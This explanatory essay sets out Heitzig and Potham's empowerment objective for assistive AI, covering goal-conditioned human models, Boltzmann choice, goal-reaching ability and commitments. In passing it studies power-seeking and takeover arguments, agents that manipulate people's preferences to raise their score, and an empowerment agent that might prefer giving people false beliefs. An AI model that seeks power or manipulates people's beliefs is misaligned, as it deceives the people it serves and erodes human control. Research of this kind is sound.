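# Measuring a human's effective power to reach goals as an objective for an assistive AI

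## Helping someone without knowing what they want

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with human empowerment as its objective acts so that people become better able to reach whatever goals they might have. The usual plan for an assistant is instead to work out what a person wants and then bring that about. An assistant that aims to empower doesn't need to know the person's goal, but it does need a measure of the person's ability so that it can compare its possible actions by how much ability each would leave the person with. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and a year later they rebuilt it from axioms.

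### A visitor, a helper and a locked door

Suppose a visitor stands in the entrance hall of an unfamiliar building with a helper robot nearby. A locked door leads to a library, a kitchen and a garden, and the key hangs on a hook that only the robot can reach. The robot is the *agent*, the AI system whose objective someone has to design. Much of the literature calls it the "robot".

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the visitor and the robot stand, where the key is, and whether the door is open. An *action* is anything one of them can do in a state, such as walking, waiting or turning the key. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot has a policy and models the visitor as having one too, which depends on the room the visitor wants to reach. A *world model* lists the possible states and available actions,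 and gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) of moving from the current state s to the next state s′ when the visitor and the robot take the combined action a. For example, turning the key might open the door with probability 0.95 and permanently jam the lock with probability 0.05.

*Discounting* makes later results count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a result n steps away counts 0.9ⁿ times as much as an immediate one. If the visitor will be in the garden in three steps provided the lock opens, the discounted probability of getting there is 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 0.69. For a ten-step route, it is about 0.33. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, discount a person's goals because a goal can lose its relevance while the person waits. They define a *possible goal* as a set of world states that someone might want to bring about. For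 example, "being in the garden" is the set of all states with the visitor in the garden, wherever the robot is.

### Inferring the goal and pursuing it

The visitor presumably wants one of the three rooms, and the standard approach is to find out which. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this approach a mathematical form, now called an assistance game. The paper starts from the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose. King Midas made a similar mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A vacuum robot that earns reward (a numerical score) for cleaning up dirt can earn the most by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

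In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and updates them as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal is for the human to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

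Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would see the two paperclips, conclude that θ is above 0.5 (0.75 on average) and make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the human, while 50 of each would be worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, which the robot takes as a sign of indifference, because this loses 0.04 on the first move but gains 3.2 on the second.

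### Doubts about inference

The 2016 definition treats the parameter θ as static, but people's wants change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lets the parameter change at every step and lets the AI's actions influence it. The parameter covers anything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. An agent may then raise its score by changing the person as well as by serving them, and the paper shows how existing alignment methods can systematically encourage questionable influence.

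Behaviour also does not identify a single goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the basic reasons. A reward that is equal everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every observation. Rescaling a reward does not change behaviour. The same behaviour may also be the best available under two different rewards. For example, walking up to the locked door is sensible whether a visitor wants to reach the library, the kitchen or the garden.

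This second doubt is weaker than it looks. Heitzig and Potham support it by citing *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), but in that paper Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also proved that, under their model of behaviour, observing two agents with the same reward but suitably different discount rates or surroundings is enough to fix the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that several rewards can fit even unlimited data, but adds that this often makes no difference, because these rewards may all lead to the same policy. The robot in the hall can know that the door should open without knowing which room the visitor wants. Heitzig and Potham write that assistance games require a true utility function that is identifiable, but requiring identifiability seems too strong.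 A robot in an assistance game can act on a belief spread over several possible utility functions, and in the office-supplies example 50 of each is the best choice under such a belief.

Serious damage comes from confident but wrong beliefs about what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides. An agent could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. When it inferred the goal from a list of two candidates that included the right one, the person always got there. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when the list omitted the right goal, and to 50 per cent when it included every square. In the failed runs, the agent pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block until time ran out, which gave the agent no further evidence. An agent that ignored goals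 and used channel-capacity empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions can affect later states, succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the agent with the short, correct list.

A wrong starting belief can also leave a person with no way to correct the agent. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants shape A, which needs the next block at the side. The robot leans towards shape B, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so a robot that gave A probability b beforehand now gives it 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.3, this is 0.46, still under one half, and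 the robot finishes B. If the person had put the block on top instead, the robot would have added the side block and also finished B. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that works, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also propose a solution within the assistance game. Their robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what the robot will conclude from them. In one class of games, this lets the robot identify the person's goal in a single step, whatever it believed at the start. The trap therefore affects robots that interpret people's actions as if those people were acting alone. Although their robot works by inferring the goal, the two researchers still judge it by the person's power. They recommend it as "maximally empowering" because it leaves the person able to convey and achieve any of the goals.

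### The case for knowing the goal

In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, a position paper from Microsoft, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems at work should instead keep an explicit, lasting record of what each person is trying to achieve, and link every request to the larger aims behind it. In their example, a user who asks for a summary of a report needs one kind of summary when preparing for a meeting and another when joining a new project.

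Molinaro and colleagues concede most of the difficulties. People leave many goals unspoken or discover them only along the way, and goals change as the work proceeds. The evidence a system can collect, such as documents, meetings and messages, is about the past, so the system may explain perfectly what someone did and still miss what they want next. They propose that the system suggest candidate goals for the person to endorse or correct, and that it ask when two plausible interpretations would lead to very different actions. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on better-worded ones from an AI.

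This is a good reply to the objection that inference must mean guessing in silence. It also exposes a weakness of the goal-free approach, because widening someone's options doesn't determine what to put in the summary. But the paper doesn't test its design, and it assumes the person has the time and standing to correct the record. Heitzig and Potham see room for a middle course. Their measure adds up a person's ability to reach every possible goal, with equal weight on each, but an agent could instead weight the goals by its beliefs about what the person wants and update those beliefs as it learns. They first want to find out how far an agent can get without such beliefs.

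### Raising ability instead

If a locked door stands between a visitor and the library, kitchen and garden, opening it helps whichever of these the visitor wants to reach. A robot that fetches the key, unlocks the door and moves out of the way serves all three possible goals without choosing among them. Heitzig and Potham's robot learned to do this in a small simulation of such a scene. To evaluate these actions, the robot needs a world model and a model of how a visitor would behave under each goal, but it does not estimate which goal the visitor has. This avoids errors from guessing the visitor's goal, but the robot may still be wrong about how people act, and someone still has to decide which possible goals to count.

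A similar idea has been tested with real users. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. In a study with 18 participants, 78 per cent preferred it to the comparison assistant. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher. The study was small, and predictable text is only a rough proxy for someone's ability to reach goals, but the results show that an assistant can be useful without asking or guessing what the program is for.

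Heitzig and Potham have another reason for their proposal, which concerns the power of AI systems themselves. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows a rough definition of power as whatever, like money, helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. If some AI systems choose actions to promote a goal, and power helps with nearly any goal, then many of those systems will have a reason to gather power. They may not stop at a modest amount, since more power usually helps more. Bales lays out this argument without fully accepting it, and guesses that AI will not seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. But if power helps with nearly any goal, giving a person power is also a way to help them when their goal is unknown.

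People might also lose power without any system seizing it. Bales mentions the possibility that AI, as it spreads, makes the world too complex for humans to understand or shape. Heitzig and Potham point to a 2025 position paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment. No single step in such a process need look alarming, which is a reason for agents to track human power as they act. Such tracking will not cover every kind of loss. Bales distinguishes losing the capacity to build a flourishing life from being subjected to illegitimate control and from humanity losing influence over the course of civilisation. A measure of what each person can achieve applies most directly to the first.

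The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's capability approach assesses how well off people are by what they can do and be, while other approaches look at income or satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham name it as their inspiration, but they avoid listing the capabilities that matter most, because such a list is hard to draw up and would require an AI system to deeply understand what things mean to people. Instead, they measure people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals and rely mainly on the structure of the world model: which states exist, who can do what, and how likely each result is.

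Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, and Ram Potham is an independent researcher. They posted the first version of their proposal on 31 July 2025 and a revision on 4 August. That proposal gave formulas chosen to meet a list of requirements, methods for computing them and the small simulation. The August 2026 version is theoretical. It states the requirements as axioms and proves which formulas they allow. The axioms leave some choices open, which Heitzig and Potham make on grounds of simplicity. They present the result as a hypothesis and call for independent attempts to break it. It remains an open question whether one number can capture a person's ability to reach goals well enough for an agent to act on it, and whether such an agent would help people without gathering power for itself.

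## How the agent assumes a person would act

Unlocking a door helps a visitor only if the visitor walks through it, so the robot in the entrance hall has to predict what the visitor would do next. Heitzig and Potham give the robot a *goal-conditioned human policy*, which has a separate set of action probabilities for each possible goal.

### One policy for each possible goal

Suppose the door is open and the passage behind it branches three ways. The assumed policy might be that a visitor who wants the garden turns left 95 per cent of the time, and one who wants the kitchen goes straight on just as reliably. For the garden, the kitchen and the library in turn, the robot supposes that the visitor wants to go there and computes how likely they would be to arrive. It never needs the probability that the visitor has any particular goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation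 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe this as a counterfactual question: how capable would the person be of attaining this goal if they were pursuing it?

The separation is less clear when other people are involved. Whether the visitor reaches the garden may depend on what a second visitor does, which depends on what the second visitor wants. Heitzig and Potham have the agent average over all the goals that other people might have, and in the 2025 paper the agent does the same for everyone when it plans ahead. A fixed, uniform distribution over goals is still a kind of belief, although it involves no guess about any particular person.

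Someone also has to supply the policy. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, so the agent wouldn't need data on each individual. Learning how people act for each goal looks harder, because records of behaviour seldom include the goal behind it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues face this problem in their proposal to estimate how often people achieve their goals from the logs of a deployed system. This requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing in each stretch of the log. The agent can avoid inferring goals while it acts, but whoever trains its model of people may still have to infer them.

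### Habit and deliberate choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham built the human policy out of parts. With some probability the person acts out of habit and follows a default policy, which also reflects social norms. Otherwise the person deliberates: for each action a they estimate q(a), the discounted probability that it will lead to the goal, and then choose by the *Boltzmann rule*:

probability of a = exp(β_h · q(a)) / (sum of exp(β_h · q(a′)) over all available actions a′)

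Under this rule, the person is more likely to choose better actions but could choose any action. The rationality parameter β_h sets how strongly the person favors better actions. When β_h is zero, they choose at random, and as β_h grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best action approaches one.

For example, a visitor might choose between a side door, which leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and a front door, which leads there with probability 0.4. With two actions, only the difference between these probabilities matters. Here it is 0.5, so the odds in favour of the side door are exp(0.5 · β_h) to 1. The visitor picks the side door 50 per cent of the time when β_h is 0, 73 per cent when it is 2, 92 per cent when it is 5 and over 99 per cent when it is 10.

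If the visitor also acts out of habit 30 per cent of the time, and the habit favours the front door nine times in ten, then with β_h at 5 the chance of the side door is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.92, or about 68 per cent. Even if the visitor deliberated perfectly the rest of the time, the chance would be only 73 per cent.

Heitzig and Potham let β_h vary from state to state, which gives the agent a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. They suggest estimating β_h from observation, and cite work on classifying mental workload from brain recordings. If β_h is still uncertain, the agent can average over a range of values.

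### How error rates translate into β_h

When a person chooses between one action that is sure to reach the goal and one that cannot reach it, the Boltzmann rule gives an error rate of 1/(1 + exp(β_h)), which is close to exp(−β_h) when errors are rare. Heitzig and Potham assume, without measurements to support it, that people typically err between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the time. An error rate of 5 per cent gives β_h ≈ −ln 0.05, or about 3, and 0.1 per cent gives β_h ≈ −ln 0.001, or about 7.

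Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that a value of β_h also means nothing without a scale for the scores. Doubling every score and halving β_h leaves the choices unchanged. The goal-reaching model has a natural scale because its scores are discounted probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

But the range from 3 to 7 matches those error rates only when one action is much better than the other. If two actions differ by 0.1, a person with β_h at 3 takes the worse one 43 per cent of the time, and a person with β_h at 7 still does so a third of the time. Discounting produces many such small gaps. For example, suppose a visitor in a corridor is ten steps from the garden and can step forward or back. Stepping back adds two steps to the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no later mistakes, going forward scores 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and going back scores 0.9¹², or 0.28. With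 β_h at 7, the modelled visitor goes forward only 61 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone who wants to reach the garden would step back that often. A designer who sets β_h from error rates in simple choices will therefore underestimate how well people do in long tasks.

### Where the Boltzmann rule comes from

The rule has several independent derivations, and Pitis traces the best known to Luce's 1959 work on choice. This derivation assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their scores, not on which other actions are available. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the scores differ by d. With three actions, the odds of the best over the worst equal the odds of the best over the middle one times the odds of the middle one over the worst. So ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

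Pitis takes an argument Luce made to describe human choice and uses it to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, but acknowledges where the assumption fails. For example, given eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another, the Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined 91 per cent of the probability.

The same flaw can distort an estimate of what a person is able to do. With β_h at 3, a visitor who can either open the right door or wait opens the door 95 per cent of the time. If the world model lists ten places to wait as ten separate actions, the figure drops to 67 per cent, even though the visitor and the building are the same. Pitis describes a known remedy, the nested logit model, in which the person chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it, though someone still has to decide which actions are similar.

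### Expectations about other people and about the agent

How promising an action looks to a person depends on what they expect others to do. In the 2025 model, each person has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, which reflect social norms and may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham note that these beliefs, people's habits, and how often people fall back on those habits are the only parts of the world model that depend heavily on social meaning. They think systems based on language models already understand norms well enough to supply these parts.

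The modelled person expects the agent to take whichever action is worst for their goal, among those it has not bindingly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption to give the agent a reason to bind itself, and say that it "is not for realism". Suppose the visitor can ring a bell and the robot is free to respond or to ignore it. Ringing then scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so the modelled visitor rings half the time. If the robot binds itself to open the door whenever the bell rings, ringing scores close to 1, and a visitor with β_h at 3 rings 95 per cent of the time. This commitment makes the visitor more capable, and the robot does not have to guess which room they want.

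This pessimism affects only the person's choices. When the agent estimates how likely those choices are to succeed, it uses its own actual policy.

It isn't clear that the worst-case assumption is needed. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person faces two buttons and the agent has not committed to what either will do. They find that if the person expects an average of the agent's possible actions instead of the worst one, both buttons still look equally good. The person still presses one at random, so the agent has the same reason to commit itself.

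### Which side of the road

Heitzig and Potham use a traffic example to show how modelled norms can shape the agent's behaviour. The agent drives among several people where the norm is to keep right, and collisions reduce people's later ability to reach goals. Suppose each modelled driver expects 95 per cent of other people to keep right, and a collision would prevent the driver from reaching their goal. Ignoring the agent's car, keeping right scores 0.95 and keeping left 0.05. A driver with β_h = 5 then keeps right 99 per cent of the time. The agent will harm far fewer people's prospects if it keeps right too, so it follows the norm without being told to.

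When there is only one oncoming driver, that driver has no other people to form beliefs about and expects the worst of the agent, which is a collision on either side. Both sides score the same, so a driver with no habits picks one at random. The agent can prevent this random choice by committing itself to either side.

The driver's habit can break the tie between left and right. Suppose the driver keeps right out of habit 30 per cent of the time and otherwise deliberates with β_h = 5. The driver then keeps right more than 99 per cent of the time if the agent commits to the right, but keeps left only 70 per cent of the time if it commits to the left. The agent therefore commits to the right.

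Heitzig and Potham (2026) repeat the claim about norms as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. They limit it to norms that generally help people reach their goals. The hypothesis also depends on the agent correctly modelling what people expect. An agent with an outdated picture of local customs would follow the old ones.

### Why the person does not respond to the agent's plan

Game theorists often assume each player *best-responds*, that is, chooses whatever works best against the other player's policy. The person's and the agent's policies would then depend on each other, so the agent would have to solve for both together. A pair of policies that are best responses to each other is an equilibrium, and there may be several. On the empty road, both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, so the agent would have to guess which one the person had in mind.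 Learning would also be harder, because each side's behaviour would change while the other was still adapting to it.

Heitzig and Potham avoid both problems by having the agent work out each person's policy first and its own policy afterwards. This is also closer to real life, where people can't inspect an AI system's policy but can see how it has behaved so far. The 2026 paper allows for this by letting the state record past events. If the robot has answered the bell ten times running, it can assume that the visitor will ring more readily than on the first day. This requires a larger world model, since states must carry some history.

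Such a model leaves out some of what people do. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes one paperclip and one staple because of what the robot will conclude from that choice. A person in the 2025 model would have no reason to send such a signal unless the robot had already committed to responding.

The 2026 paper goes further and takes the whole human policy as an input, so its axioms apply to any model of people. The 2025 model remains in an appendix as one example, with its habits, Boltzmann choice and beliefs about others, but without the worst-case assumption. To show that commitments are beneficial, Heitzig and Potham now assume a perfectly rational person who thinks the agent might take any action it has not ruled out. It is much more plausible that someone would think this than that they would always expect the worst.

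This makes the theory more general, but it leaves out the hard problem of modelling the person accurately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results for the modelled person apply to the actual person only as far as the model is accurate. A wrong model can lead to harm even when every later formula is right.

### One person, several predictions

The 2025 model also does not always give a single prediction. It predicts a person's action from how good that action looks, which depends on what the person will do later, and it predicts those later actions in the same way. If the world never returns to an earlier state, the agent can work backwards from the last step to a single prediction. If it can return, several predictions may be consistent.

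Heitzig and Potham demonstrate this with a two-state example. In one state, the person can stay, which earns a reward of 1 every time, or leave for a state that earns nothing and has no way out. The discount factor is 0.99. Staying is better, but how much better depends on p, the probability that the person will choose to stay again. For β_h between about 0.20 and 0.78, they report up to three values of p that satisfy the equations. At β_h = 0.275, they report 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72.

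The lowest value can be read as pessimism. The person sees little advantage in staying, so they take little care to stay and often leave, which confirms their low opinion of it. At the highest value, the person expects to keep staying. This makes staying valuable enough to be careful about, so they do tend to stay, and their expectation is also confirmed.

The printed figures do not fit the equations, which reduce to p = 1/(1 + exp(−β_h/(1 − 0.99p))). This equation has three solutions only for β_h between about 0.07 and 0.29. At β_h = 0.2, they are 0.63, 0.93 and very nearly 1. The error affects a method Heitzig and Potham consider, which starts from β_h = 0, where choice is random, and follows the solution as β_h rises. They expect this to track the optimistic solution for a while, but in the reduced equation it tracks the pessimistic one.

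These values of β_h are far below the range from 3 to 7 because the example gives a reward at every step and its scores can approach 100. The same problem can arise at realistic values with a goal that a person reaches only once. Suppose a stiff lock opens on 2 per cent of tries, and before each try the visitor may give up and leave for good. With β_h at 7 and almost no discounting, the equations again have three solutions. In the pessimistic one, the visitor makes each further try with probability 0.58 and gets in about 3 per cent of the time. In the optimistic one, they almost never give up and get in about 93 per cent of the time. An agent could rate the same visitor as nearly helpless or highly capable, depending on which solution its algorithm found. A deadline would leave only the pessimistic solution, because the agent would work back from the last permitted try and arrive at 3 per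 cent or less, however late the deadline was.

Pitis analyses a version of Boltzmann choice that has a single solution whenever the discount factor is below 1. The 2025 model values a state at the average score of the actions the person would take there. Pitis values it at (1/β_h) · ln(sum of exp(β_h · q(a))), which is higher because it includes a bonus for having a choice. That bonus builds up over time, which would cause a different distortion here. With β_h at 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, the modelled visitor would prefer choosing between two pointless actions forever, worth about 23, to reaching a goal, worth 1.

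The 2026 formulas avoid the ambiguity because Heitzig and Potham take the human policy as given and assume a finite world without loops. Anyone who builds a human policy from the 2025 equations for a world with loops still has to deal with it.

### Evidence from real people

Recent evidence on how well such models predict people is thin. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses data from experiments, including one in which subjects chose among four dresses. It compares a model of people as "noisy" maximisers, who pursue their preferences with some errors, with models in which people follow other decision procedures exactly. For all but a few subjects, the noisy-maximiser model generally gave more focused information about what was good for them. Most of its fits were also better than random behaviour would be likely to produce. This lends some support to the general idea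 of error-prone maximising, but none to the exponential formula in particular. Choosing a dress also differs greatly from pursuing a goal over many steps among other people.

The 2025 gridworld simulation used a simulated person, so the robot's success can't show whether its model of human behavior fits real people. Heitzig and Potham themselves call tests with human subjects "crucially needed".

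## Combining the person's policy with the agent's own

The assumed human policy describes what a person would do to pursue each goal, but whether they reach it also depends on what the agent does. Heitzig and Potham define the person's *effective goal-reaching ability*, C, as the discounted probability that the person reaches a particular goal from the current state if they follow the assumed policy for that goal and the agent follows its own policy.

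### Calculating C

The agent calculates C for a state s and a goal g from the values of C in the states that could come next:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the world has ended in s without the goal.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ_h × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state and γ_h is the discount factor for the person's goals.

The expected value is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the person's assumed policy for g, the agent's policy, and chance events such as a jammed lock. They also depend on other people's behaviour, which the agent averages over all the goals those people might have.

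Suppose a visitor who wants to reach the garden stands at a locked door, and the robot holds the key. Turning the key opens the lock with probability 0.95 and otherwise jams it for good. Behind the door is a fork, where the visitor turns the right way with probability 0.95 and otherwise reaches a dead end. The discount factor is 0.9. C is 1 in the garden and 0.9 × 0.95 × 1, or 0.855, at the fork. If the robot's policy is to turn the key, C at the locked door is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.855, or 0.73. If its policy is to turn the key half the time and otherwise throw it away, C at the door is only 0.37, although the visitor is just as competent.

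The calculation stops as soon as the goal holds, so C measures whether a person can reach a goal, not whether they can keep it. A visitor who steps into the garden and is immediately locked out again still counts as having reached the garden. Other goals concern a whole course of events, such as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples of eating an apple after finishing the coffee and never entering a certain room. The formula can handle both if each state records what has happened so far, but success at never entering the room then becomes certain only at the end of the period considered.

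C also doesn't depend on who brought the result about. If the robot carries every visitor into the garden whatever they do, C is 1 for the goal of being in the garden. The visitors' lack of choice shows up only in the other goals, where C is 0.

### What the person expects and what will happen

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, the agent estimates each person's chance of success in two ways. The first estimate, the person's *expected ability*, is the chance as the person sees it, given their worst-case view of the agent. The agent uses this estimate only to predict how the person will act. It then calculates the second, the actual ability C, from those predicted actions, its own real policy and its best predictions of everyone else's behaviour.

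The visitor with the bell shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the visitor can ring only once, and the robot will in fact open the door if they do. Without a commitment, the visitor's expected ability is 0, but C is 0.5 because they still ring half the time. With a commitment and β_h at 3, both numbers rise to 0.95. The robot responds to the bell the same way in both cases, so C rises only because the visitor now knows how it will respond.

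False beliefs can also raise C. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people must each cooperate or defect, and each wrongly believes that the other will defect. Each expects a 1/3 chance of reaching their goal by cooperating and a 1/6 chance by defecting, so both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. If their beliefs about each other were correct, one would cooperate and the other would defect, and their chances of success would be 1/3 and 1 respectively. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an agent might therefore prefer to give people false beliefs about each other.

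The 2026 formulas contain no separate term for expected ability, because the person's expectations already shape the human policy the agent is given.

### One policy for every goal

When the agent considers a different goal, it changes the policy it assumes for the visitor but keeps its own policy the same. The agent's policy depends only on the state, which does not include anyone's goal, so it can't plan to unlock the garden for visitors who want the garden and the kitchen for visitors who want the kitchen.

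This leaves the agent two ways to help. It can remove obstacles to many goals, as when it unlocks the door in the hall. It can also respond to what people do, since their actions change the state. A robot in an assistance game has more information. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, it sees the person's latest action before choosing its own, and its choice can also depend on its belief about the person's goal.

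In practice, the difference may be small. If the state records where the visitor has walked, the robot can unlock the garden gate for anyone who goes up to it, as a robot that had inferred the goal would do. The 2025 model also limits this resemblance, because when its agent forecasts future states, it assumes that people may change their goals at any moment and draws new ones at random for each step. The agent therefore can't use a visitor's walk to the gate to predict what they will want a minute later.

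A response helps only if it serves the goal the person is pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, 90 per cent of the time, delivers whichever of two goals the person pursues and otherwise fails, so C is 0.9 for each goal. If someone swaps the two results and the person carries on as before, C falls to 0 for both, although an observer could still infer the person's goal from the results as easily as before. A person who noticed the swap would change what they did, so the zeros apply only to someone who doesn't notice.

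### The two-button example

A *commitment* is an announced, binding restriction on what the agent will do later. In Heitzig and Potham's main illustration, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. The robot can do a task immediately or wait for the person to press one of two buttons. Before waiting, it can choose to commit to doing A after one button and B after the other.

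To compare these choices, the agent needs to combine the person's C for task A with their C for task B. With the reliability exponent ζ set to 2, the person's individual power is log₂(C_A² + C_B²) bits. Without discounting, the results are:

| The robot's choice | C for task A | C for task B | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do task A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with a secret plan for unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
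| Commit, with a person who always presses correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit, with a person who presses correctly 90 per cent of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

A secret plan scores lowest, even if the robot intends to respond helpfully to each button. The person doesn't know which button does what, so they can only guess, with a one-half chance of reaching either goal. The squares of these two chances add up to a half, and the base-2 logarithm of a half is −1. If ζ were 1, the chances would be added without squaring, giving a total of 1, and the secret plan would tie with doing A at once.

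If p is the probability that the person presses the right button, committing beats acting at once when 2p² > 1, or when p is above about 0.71. Under the Boltzmann rule with two buttons, this requires β_h to be above about 0.88. A robot that judged its options by the person's power right after its first move would therefore commit itself unless it thought the person very error-prone. A higher reliability exponent raises the threshold for p, for instance to about 0.79 at ζ = 3.

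In Heitzig and Potham's full description, the person can also press neither button, and the robot may then do either task. They omit this option from their figures. A person who sometimes presses nothing by mistake presses the right button less often. If the robot does A whenever the person presses neither button, the threshold for β_h rises to ln 3, or about 1.1. This is still well below the range of 3 to 7 that they consider typical.

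The buttons stand for any signal, including words. An agent that commits to responding to certain commands in certain ways gives those commands a meaning people can rely on. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to become an instruction-following assistant this way, without estimating what anyone wants.

### A general result on commitments

Heitzig and Potham generalise the example in a theorem, which appears in slightly different forms in both papers. The 2026 version makes these assumptions:

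- At the start, the agent can bind itself to any *pure policy*, a policy that picks one definite action in each state.
- There is only one person, who is perfectly rational and thinks the agent might take any action it has not ruled out.
- The person's possible goals do not depend on whether the agent commits itself.
- The agent always takes the action that scores highest for long-term power.

The theorem states that it is then optimal for the agent to commit to the pure policy it would have followed anyway, and that this is usually strictly better than the alternatives. The proof compares two worlds in which the agent behaves identically, but the person knows what the agent will do in only one of them. A perfectly rational person with correct knowledge does at least as well at every goal as one who has to guess.

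This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Heitzig and Potham draw. It compares announcing a plan with keeping it secret, but not with announcing a different one. The two-button example is a counterexample to the stronger claim. If the person has to guess, the robot's best uncommitted policy is to do A whichever button they press, which gives 0 bits. Committing to that policy also gives 0 bits, while committing to a different task for each button gives 1 bit. The proof goes wrong where it assesses the person's behaviour under another commitment as if the agent were still following its original plan.

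Even the weaker conclusion is guaranteed only for the person's ability in a given state, and knowing the agent's plan may also change which states the person goes to. Suppose a visitor wants wine. They can find it in the kitchen nine times out of ten, or in the cellar every time if the stairs are lit, but they can't get back up from the cellar. If the visitor isn't sure that the robot will light the stairs, they go to the kitchen. If the robot promises to light them, the visitor goes to the cellar. The promise raises C for wine from 0.9 to 1 but reduces what the visitor can do afterwards, so an agent whose objective includes the person's long-term power might do better to make no promise.

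The theorem is still a good reason to expect such an agent to make commitments, but the designer can't assume that announcing the existing plan will be the best commitment.

### A few buttons for many goals

An agent can rarely explain its whole policy to someone. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an agent with a small number of buttons, each of which it can label with one complete policy. When the person presses a button, the agent must follow that policy. A perfectly rational person presses whichever button serves their goal best, so their C for each goal is the highest value any button gives for that goal. If the agent maximizes only the person's immediate power, it should look for the set of policies that together cover the possible goals best.

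Suppose the robot has two buttons for three rooms, the garden, the kitchen and the library. If each button unlocks one door, the person can reach two of the rooms for sure, which is worth 1 bit. Now suppose the kitchen and library share a passage, and the robot has a 90 per cent chance of unlocking both. One button can then be for the garden and the other for this pair. The squared probabilities of reaching each room add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62, which is worth 1.39 bits. The person doesn't have to tell the robot which of the paired rooms they want, because they can walk there themselves.

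Realistic problems have too many policies to compare every set. Heitzig and Potham suggest adapting *k-means clustering*, a standard method of sorting items into groups. The agent picks one random goal for each button and finds the best policy for that goal. It then assigns every goal to the button whose policy serves it best, finds a new policy for each group, and repeats these steps until little changes. The outcome can depend on the starting goals. In the example, if the agent starts with the kitchen and the library, it may settle on one button for each and leave out the garden.

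### What the axioms settle

The 2025 paper simply defined C as a probability. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham instead start from six conditions that they think any measure of this ability should meet:

- **C1, consequentialism.** C depends only on how likely each course of events is, given the policies of the person, the agent and everyone else.
- **C2, zero grounding.** C is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
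- **C3, upper bound.** C is 1 if the goal already holds and less than 1 otherwise.
- **C4, recursion.** Before the goal holds or the world ends, C depends only on the possible values of C in the next state and their probabilities.
- **C5, monotonicity.** This dependence is continuous, and better prospects in the next state always raise C.
- **C6, independence.** If two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, the value of C in that state does not affect which situation is better.

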